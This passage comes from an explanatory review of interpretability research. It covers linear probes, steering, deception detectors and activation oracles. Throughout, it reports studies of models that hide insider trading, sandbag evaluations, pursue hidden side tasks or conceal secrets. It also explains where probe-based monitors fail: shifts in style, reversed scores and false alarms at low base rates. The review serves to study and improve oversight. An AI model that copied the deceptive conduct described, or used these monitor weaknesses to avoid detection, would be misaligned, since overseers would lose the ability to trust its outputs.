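| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
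| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's predictions depend heavily on part of speech, but removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer does no harm, even though probes detect these boundaries well above the 59% that guessing would give. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. BERT may still use phrase boundaries earlier in the network, because when the team hid the words and removed this information from middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse.

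Removal can also destroy too much information. For grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. The paper then tests a method based on differences between class averages, which removes only one direction per class, or 41 for grammatical relations. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, while removing 41 random directions caused almost no loss. This is better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the effect is much smaller than the original 7% accuracy implied.

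Neither method isolates a concept perfectly. Deleting a direction also deletes anything along it that is correlated with the property, and may leave behind information about the property that a linear probe can't read.

### Adding a direction

Marks and Tegmark instead shifted LLaMA-2's activations along a probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true. The prompt gave two labelled examples and then a new statement, such as a claim about what a Spanish word means, for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction at the statement's last word and full stop, scaled to move the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

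They measured the result as a normalised indirect effect. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE":

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones.

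In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when added to false statements, and an opposite effect of 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. The logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses something along the difference-of-means direction to classify statements as true or false.

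They are weaker evidence that the model is using a representation of truth. The difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely texts had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, although probes trained on those texts were poor at classifying truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true Spanish translations are also much more probable as text than false ones. An intervention can therefore show that a direction affects the model's output without showing that it represents what researchers think it does.

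The result also depends on which output researchers measure. Bajwa and Poesio pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards treating low-stakes conversations as high-stakes. Logistic regression was a better detector than the difference of means on real conversations, but its directions had less effect on the model's yes-or-no judgement of a conversation. At double strength, the effect was 0.32, compared with 1.34 for the difference of means. When the model wrote its own replies under the stronger intervention, their average rating for high-stakes content rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The ranking of methods differed for sycophancy, where logistic regression with attention pooling shifted the model's judgements more reliably than the difference of means.

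### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) emphasises that probes can agree on nearly every example and still have different directions. Accuracy alone can't show which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) identifies one way that training can select a bad direction. In a finite sample, a direction that the model doesn't use will still have a small covariance with the target by chance. Consider an ordinary least-squares probe with two uncorrelated inputs. Each input's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Suppose the model uses the first input, which has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 9, but not the second, which has a variance of 0.01 and a chance covariance of 0.01. The weights are 0.09 and 1, so the probe's direction points almost entirely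 along the input that the model doesn't use.

The probe still predicts well because the ignored input barely varies and so contributes little to the probe's score. But a step of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the ignored input by ten standard deviations and the used input by less than a hundredth of one. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each input's variance. With a constant of 1, the weights become about 0.089 for the used input and 0.01 for the ignored one, so the direction points mostly along the used input.

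In the paper's experiments, least-squares probes decoded their targets but failed when used for interventions. This happened on a toy transformer even with exhaustive data, so chance covariances can't be the whole explanation. Ridge probes mostly worked, but their penalty was chosen by testing interventions, so regularisation doesn't remove the need for such tests. Logistic regression makes a similar correction for variance, which may partly explain why its directions had weaker effects in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

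Even a direction that affects the model may combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B by how closely they aligned with a truth probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

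They then removed features while the model followed an instruction to answer incorrectly. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score than the shared features did. When the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap in answers narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. Some gap is expected because the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. Removing the shared features also did not make the model more truthful. Answers changed for 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those changes were from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true.

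## Do linear probes keep working on data unlike their training data?

A probe used for monitoring needs to work on conversations that differ from its training examples, even if it doesn't reveal what information the model itself uses. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Deception is a demanding test case because natural examples of models lying strategically are scarce, so researchers train probes on artificial lies and hope the probes will also detect more realistic ones.

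### From simple lies to concealed insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two artificial datasets. One pairs instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains role-playing scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie. They then tested the probes on more elaborate deception by Llama-3.3-70B, in which the model concealed that it had traded on inside information or deliberately did badly on an evaluation of dangerous knowledge (known as sandbagging).

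The probe's AUROC on these tests was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

But ordinary chat is an easy comparison because it has nothing to do with deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, says the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself. For example, the probe fired on honest confessions of earlier lies. A probe built from a single question, like the one for sleeper agents, did poorly on these tests. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts, so the results don't show that activations added much. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

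### How many alarms are right?

Even if a probe performed this well in real use, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose it detects 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones, and that one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, or 999. The share of alarms that are right is

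95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

If one response in 100 were deceptive, 49% of the alarms would be right, with the same probe and AUROC. If one in 1,000 were deceptive, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. The rate on real traffic could easily be higher than 1%, because that traffic includes honest conversations about lying, fraud and fiction.

These flags could still be useful, because someone who read the 1,094 flagged responses, about 1% of the traffic, would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a system that automatically blocked every flagged response would mostly block honest ones.

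### Changes of style and scenario

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested how well probes work after a superficial change to the data. The probes used activations from Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The main training data were answers to factual questions, given under instructions to be honest or to lie. On clean test data, AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

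Kumar then tried eight other styles, including slang, sarcasm and pirate speech. Average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the largest model. The largest model's activations still contained the necessary information. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest.

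Varied training therefore fixed the problem with style, but a system prompt had still asked for the lies. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, so a probe could do well on this data by detecting the instruction.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction. One piece of evidence is that the direction in which activations vary most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while combining five such directions gave more than 0.90. This isn't very convincing, because a logistic regression probe also scores activations along a single direction, and it reached 0.998. Better evidence is that probes trained on one kind of deception failed on other kinds, even after Kumar allowed for differences in which layer works best.

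Smaller models show the same weakness. *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows up the same author's test of probes on five models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. That test used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but averaged 0.468 across the 30 cases in which the training and test datasets differed. Probes trained on role-playing mostly ranked the sandbagging responses backwards, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

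This doesn't refute the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The small models were processing responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written, not generating deceptive responses themselves. A probe could also score well on the sandbagging data without detecting sandbagging, because a score based only on which collection a question came from reached an AUROC of 0.946.

Results also depend heavily on the exact method. In the follow-up, averaging activations over the last four tokens of each response instead of the whole response raised a Llama-3.2-3B probe's AUROC on sandbagging from 0.221 to 0.577. For Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier test gave 0.157 when the probe was trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports 0.606 for the same model and pair of datasets, using a later layer, among other differences.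 A single AUROC is therefore weak evidence about whether a type of deception is detectable in a model.

### Why a probe can rank cases backwards

An AUROC far below 0.5 shows that the information is still present, because reversing the scores would give a good detector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for such a score than that the model is disguising what it knows. The explanation is based on a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should tell to an ally while giving a rival the opposite value.

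Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the secret bit always matches the answer the model should give. The labels then can't determine which of the two the probe learns to detect. In conversations with a rival, the bit and the answer are always opposite, so a probe that detects the answer will rank the bits backwards. If the probe's AUROC for the bit is a in these conversations, its AUROC for the answer is 1 − a.

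Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play this game until it gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer, which means its scores were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000, so the true bit could still be read from the model's activations. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity caused the failures in other experiments, but the result does show that a reversed probe is weak evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

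A probe that does well on honest conversations can still fail on deceptive ones. In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Reversing the first probe's output would have fixed it, but nobody could have known to do that without labelled examples of deception.

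### Can better training make probes transfer?

Researchers have tried to find more general directions by changing the instructions, the activations or the amount of data that they use for training.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on contrast pairs of factual statements under honest and deceptive system prompts. They left out the last five tokens so that the probes couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice among three layers.

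Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The generic prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-round probe gave 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick the probes. When they picked the best of the 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

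A specialised probe can avoid some of a generic probe's errors. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions to protect the company's reputation but gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies correctly scored it as honest. Specialised probes help most when developers know which type of deception to expect, which is hardest with a new model.

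A second approach restricts the probe to a few directions that seem relevant. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) asked a model to answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. The probe's input is then just three numbers per activation, one for each direction. On Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, this improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, but performance was somewhat worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Finding the directions requires no labelled lies, but someone has to choose the characters.

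Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which activations on the role-playing data varied most and used labelled examples from the test setting to select between 8 and 15 of them. Probes trained on the role-playing data using only these directions did almost as well as probes trained on the test setting. The directions that an ordinary role-playing probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests that such a probe relies on surface features of its training data.

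A monitor for a new kind of deception won't have labelled examples for choosing directions, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. Keeping the 19 highest-rated directions raised AUROC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, which is 78% of the improvement from choosing with labelled examples. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of that improvement.

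These partial successes fit a view between one truth direction for all tasks and a separate direction for each. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes for different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks with aligned directions. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of perpendicular. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general and specific truth directions. Probes along the general directions can detect many kinds of falsehood, but the specific directions work better for changing a model's behaviour.

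The other option is to collect far more varied data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They avoided the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. In most of their training examples, the conversation itself reveals the falsehood, for instance when an assistant misreports the result of a search.

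The best probe tested detected agents carrying out hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977. The probe's small advantage may not come from better detection of deception, because the activations may reflect the agent's system prompt, which the monitor wasn't given. In a more informative test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal in identical words, but only one was lying. No text monitor could tell them apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

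This probe is a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well with the same data. Results on model organisms also vary. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt induced the lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But the activation probes did much worse on 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs the researchers had verified. They concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their newer probes are highly effective in this setting.

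### What happens when the model changes?

Developers update their models often, and retraining every probe for each version would be inconvenient. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether old probes still work on newer models. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests, rather than deception, on four base models, which predict text but haven't yet learned to act as assistants. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

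Tsatsos measured each model's safety direction, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. This direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successor models. Even so, the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the kind of prompts they were trained on, and by at most 0.053 on prompts from another source.

Rotation does less damage than one might expect. If safe and unsafe activations form two equally large, round clouds, a rotation by an angle θ leaves a share cos θ of the separation between them. For 30 degrees, that is 87%. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance between the average scores, in standard deviations, then

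AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. 87% of that separation is 1.81, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. The distilled models kept more of the separation, 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

Thresholds were much less reliable than rankings. Tsatsos trained the probes on prompts where alarming words appear in both classes, such as questions about killing a Python process (stopping a program) and killing a person. At the default threshold, the probes for the base models flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from another source, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the share of these harmless prompts flagged was 38% to 68%. AUROC can stay stable when this happens, because a general rise in scores pushes more prompts over a fixed threshold without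 changing their ranking.

Changing the data caused an even larger problem. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new one. A developer who reuses a probe on new data therefore needs to recalibrate its threshold and measure its false alarms again, even if its AUROC has barely changed.

Transfer between unrelated models is harder because their activations can have different sizes and their coordinates don't correspond. *Rift* (2026) instead describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 reference examples, which gives 48 numbers that can be compared across models. A deception probe trained this way on Alibaba's Qwen also worked on Microsoft's Phi-3 and on SmolLM2, a small open model.

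Some changes are riskier than an ordinary update. In particular, training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google has used probes like these in its Gemini language models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are easier to label than deception because experts can judge them by reading them, without knowing what the model believes. But many legitimate security questions look like attacks, and real requests differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

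The table shows the share of attacks that each of four classifiers missed. The rolling probe combines attention pooling with a rolling average over ten tokens. The last row is for a language model instructed to classify each request.

| Classifier | Very long prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks disguised by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
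| Attention probe | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The rolling probe mostly solved the length problem without training on long examples. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. Neither change solved the problem of disguised attacks, and multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect even though the training data included some. The best probes aren't strictly linear, because they pass activations through a small neural network before scoring them.

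Kramár and colleagues got their best results from a cascade, in which the probe passes only uncertain cases to a language model, as McKenzie and colleagues had recommended. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the comparison was large. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. These findings informed the probes Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

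Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and a more accurate one examines only those it flags. The system used 5.4 times less compute than running the more accurate kind of classifier on every exchange, with similar robustness. To reduce compute further, Anthropic then trained linear probes, which worked better when combined with a separate classifier. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies now use cascades that start with a probe.

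A cascade makes the base-rate problem easier to manage because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. If a second classifier confirmed 90% of the deceptive responses and 5% of the honest ones, about 86 correct alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so 63% of the alarms would be right. The second classifier would have to be that accurate on cases the probe had already misclassified, which may be harder than average. It also couldn't recover the five deceptive responses the probe had missed.

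## How does an activation oracle answer questions about activations?

A single activation oracle can answer questions about many properties, including ones nobody anticipated during training, whereas each property needs its own linear probe. Activation oracles developed from experiments in which language models described activations without special training.

### Readers without training

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copied activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a first prompt and saved the activation at one token. Then they ran it on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about x", and, at a chosen layer, replaced the activation at "x" with the saved one. The model continued the second prompt without access to the first, so anything specific in the continuation had to come from the saved activation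 or from the model's general knowledge.

In one example, the first prompt was "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the second listed a few names with short descriptions before the placeholder. The researchers used Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and took the activation at the last token of the first prompt. The continuation described a country in the United Kingdom when the activation came from layer 1 or 2, a title held by queens when it came from layer 4, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife when it came from layer 5, and Diana herself when it came from layer 6. The model apparently needs several layers to combine the words of the name.

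Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared their method, Patchscopes, with linear probes on 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive or a country's currency from the activation at the end of its name. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six tasks, less accurate on one and about equal on the rest. On the chief executive task, its accuracy averaged 48%, compared with 5% for the probes.

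The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, though. A probe can only give answers that occur in its training data, and because few people run more than one company, the chief executive of a test company will rarely appear there. The researchers also counted a Patchscopes answer as correct if it appeared for any choice of layer in the second run. A correct answer doesn't prove that the activation contains the chief executive's name. The activation may only identify the company, while the layers after the insertion supply the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these later layers can add information.

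*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) developed a similar method at about the same time. It asked LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to summarise a "message" made of five copies of one activation. In a test based on text adventure games, the model had to say which of two states an object was in. The model was right roughly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

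They also noticed that the model often wrote more than the activation could justify. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest", and the rest may simply be a likely way to continue the sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word by how much the activation changed its probability:

relevancy = P(word, given the earlier words and the activation) − P(word, given the earlier words alone)

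Suppose the activation raises the probability of "Mount" from 0.01 to 0.81, and the probability of "attraction" after "popular tourist" from 0.70 to 0.75. The scores are 0.80 and 0.05, so "Mount" depends on the activation and "attraction" hardly does.

### Training the reader

A language model that has not been trained to read activations has to interpret vectors unlike any it has seen in that position. Barez and colleagues describe this mismatch as a problem with methods like Patchscopes. The obvious remedy is to train the model on activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers teach models to answer questions about images.

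For the training data, another language model wrote prompts that give an assistant a persona or a rule, along with questions and answers about each prompt. For example, a prompt might instruct the target model to talk like a pirate, and the reader model would learn to answer questions about the assistant's tone from the target model's activations. Some of the training activations came from the instruction itself. Others came only from the conversation after it, so the reader model had to infer the instruction from its effects on later tokens.

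Barez and colleagues note that it is still unclear how well such a reader generalises. Researchers trained early versions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions about system prompts or describing the features of sparse autoencoders, and mostly tested them on similar ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained readers on more varied tasks, tested them on very different ones and named them activation oracles.

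### From activation to answer

Suppose someone wants to know whether a film review is positive. They run the target model on the review, which is the target prompt, and save the activations at three tokens in layer 18. They then write an oracle prompt that gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and the question:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The first three question marks are the placeholders. The oracle processes this prompt like any other text until the end of its second layer. At each placeholder, software then adds one of the saved activations to the oracle's own. If h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the saved one, the result is

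h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the vector it joins.

For example, let h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10). The length of h is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the length of v is 10. Dividing v by 10 gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding h gives (3, 9).

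The remaining layers work as usual. Attention moves information from the placeholders to the tokens of the question and to the end of the prompt, where the oracle starts writing its answer. The answer can be a single "yes" or several sentences.

Matching the lengths lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, or differences between vectors, without manual rescaling. It also discards the vector's original length, so the oracle cannot distinguish a strong activation from a weak one in the same direction. For example, a v of (0, 0.1) would have given exactly the same result as (0, 10).

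Pan and colleagues replaced the activation at the placeholder rather than adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the oracle's own activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 with insertion after the first layer and 100,000 after the second. Adding vectors of matched length fixed this. The oracle for Llama-3.3-70B did 1% to 11% worse on three tests with insertion after the first layer rather than the second, but the two smaller open models showed no difference in training loss.

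The oracle and the target model can share one set of weights. Switching off the LoRA adapter gives the target model, which produces the activations, and switching it on gives the oracle. Sharing weights saves memory and means the oracle starts out using the same coordinates as the model it reads. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own internal computations better than other models do.

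An activation oracle is slower than a linear probe. It runs once for every token it writes, so a single answer takes more computation than producing the activation did, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

### A million training examples

The training data for the open models combine three tasks:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before, or after, these activations? | The text itself |
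| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | A language model that saw the system prompt |

Predicting nearby text needs no labels, so the supply of training examples is practically unlimited. Half of the texts came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The oracle receives the activations of some tokens and only has to predict the tokens around them. Karvonen and colleagues explain on the forum LessWrong that recovering text is trivial for a model that can see it, but difficult, and therefore useful for training, when the model has only activations. One of them calls this a bit of a trick and isn't sure how much more improvement it can yield.

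Two-thirds of the classification examples give the oracle only one activation, because if it had activations for the whole text, it could solve many of the tasks by reconstructing the text from them. The activation comes from a random position one to five tokens before the end, because oracles trained on a fixed position generalised badly.

For the system-prompt questions, Karvonen and colleagues reused data from *LatentQA*. In half of the examples, they cut the input to between one and three activations. They also tried training on descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, but dropped this because the results were mixed.

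The whole set contains about 65 million tokens, which is very small for language model training. Training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, 12 hours on the same setup for Gemma-2-9B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The team also trained an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, with several differences in method, such as updating all the weights instead of an adapter.

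In all three tasks, a person could answer correctly by reading the surrounding text, and every activation came from the original model before any further fine-tuning. The training data therefore did not teach the oracles to find knowledge that a model had acquired through fine-tuning but did not state in its output.

### Finding a concealed secret

To test whether oracles could do this anyway, Karvonen and colleagues used three families of model organisms from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025).

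Models in the Taboo family, based on Gemma-2-9B, give hints about a secret word but never say it. The user-gender models, also based on Gemma-2-9B, answer questions about health or lifestyle as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Models in the third family, based on Llama-3.3-70B, receive an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. They follow the instruction, such as to reply in Polish or in three sentences, without revealing it.

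Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can make its activations unusually easy to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data for the Taboo and gender models. They hadn't done this in an earlier draft, and interpretability methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

In the tests, a smaller language model acted as an auditor. It received the secret-keeping model's reply (usually a refusal) to a direct demand for the secret, along with the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret. One tool was the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens the activation favours. Another listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder.

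Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle without an auditor. They saved the target model's activations while it processed the same kind of demand, asked the oracle one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", and checked the answer. They wrote two questions for each family and used separate validation prompts to choose between them.

The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals). It scored 59% on hidden instructions, compared with 52%. It also beat every earlier white-box method at identifying the user's gender. It was right 97% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

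The secret-word result is the most striking because the word appears nowhere in the prompt or the reply, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. The size of the improvement also depends on which tokens the researchers choose. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions found the word 4.4% of the time when it received the activations for the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That difference is as large as the gap between the full oracle and the earlier methods. For gender, restricting the input to the last ten tokens raised accuracy from 97% to 99.5%. An auditor investigating a real secret wouldn't know the answer, so they couldn't use it to pick the best tokens.

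The two percentages for secret words may not be strictly comparable either, because Karvonen and colleagues list 20 Taboo models but took the baseline from the earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues, who describe averaging over three.

The seven-point lead on hidden instructions is less impressive. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64, so that it couldn't get the secret directly from the prompt. But the oracle is a modified copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which has some ability to decode Base64 even without the secret-keeping training. The oracle might have recovered some of the coded text from the activations and decoded it without help from the target model.

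### Where prompting did better

Black-box methods use only a model's input and output text. Cywiński and colleagues found that the best of these, which rely on specially constructed prompts, succeeded more than 90% of the time on both hidden instructions and gender. The oracle did at least as well as them on gender and secret words, but far worse on hidden instructions. Every earlier method had done poorly on secret words.

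Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the information often wasn't in the activations. The Base64 model scored only about 50% at following new kinds of instruction, compared with about 15% for the model without the extra training. If the model hasn't decoded an instruction by the time it finishes processing the prompt, its activations don't contain a decoded instruction for an oracle to find. Prompting the model to write the instruction out lets it decode the instruction as it writes.

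A similar limit applies to the other white-box methods. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues expect oracles to miss rare behaviours, such as a hidden trigger, unless the prompt brings them out.

In a small experiment on detecting false statements, prompting the model with follow-up questions about its own claims also worked about as well as using the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a detailed description of the film *Her*, and three of the 14 details in its answer were wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were wrong. Based on this single example, the team decided not to pursue the task.

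### What did fine-tuning change?

An auditor who has both the original model and a fine-tuned version may want to know what the fine-tuning did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a specialised method for this, the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averages the differences. The differences often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts are unrelated to it.

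The method uses Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn each difference into a list of tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". The method also adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how the model's writing changes. An AI agent based on GPT-5 receives these results, can question both models, and guesses what the fine-tuning was for. Agents with these results did more than twice as well at naming the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models.

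Karvonen and colleagues replaced the lens with the oracle. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports and bad medical advice. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, again to avoid unnaturally clear traces. They computed the differences for the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The GPT-5 agent received ten of the oracle's answers.

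Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than agents without any interpretability tool. The oracle needed no adjustment for the task, even though it was not trained on differences between activations. With the lens, someone has to find how much of the difference to add, and the lens works best when the amount added brings the model close to incoherence. Matching lengths makes this search unnecessary for the oracle, but a tiny difference then goes in at the same strength as a large one.

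A score of 2 means the agent roughly identified the subject, such as finance or medicine, without identifying the advice as bad. Higher scores require some sign that something is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is close to the maximum here, because five of the six models showed almost no misbehaviour on unrelated questions. The sixth, the Qwen model trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

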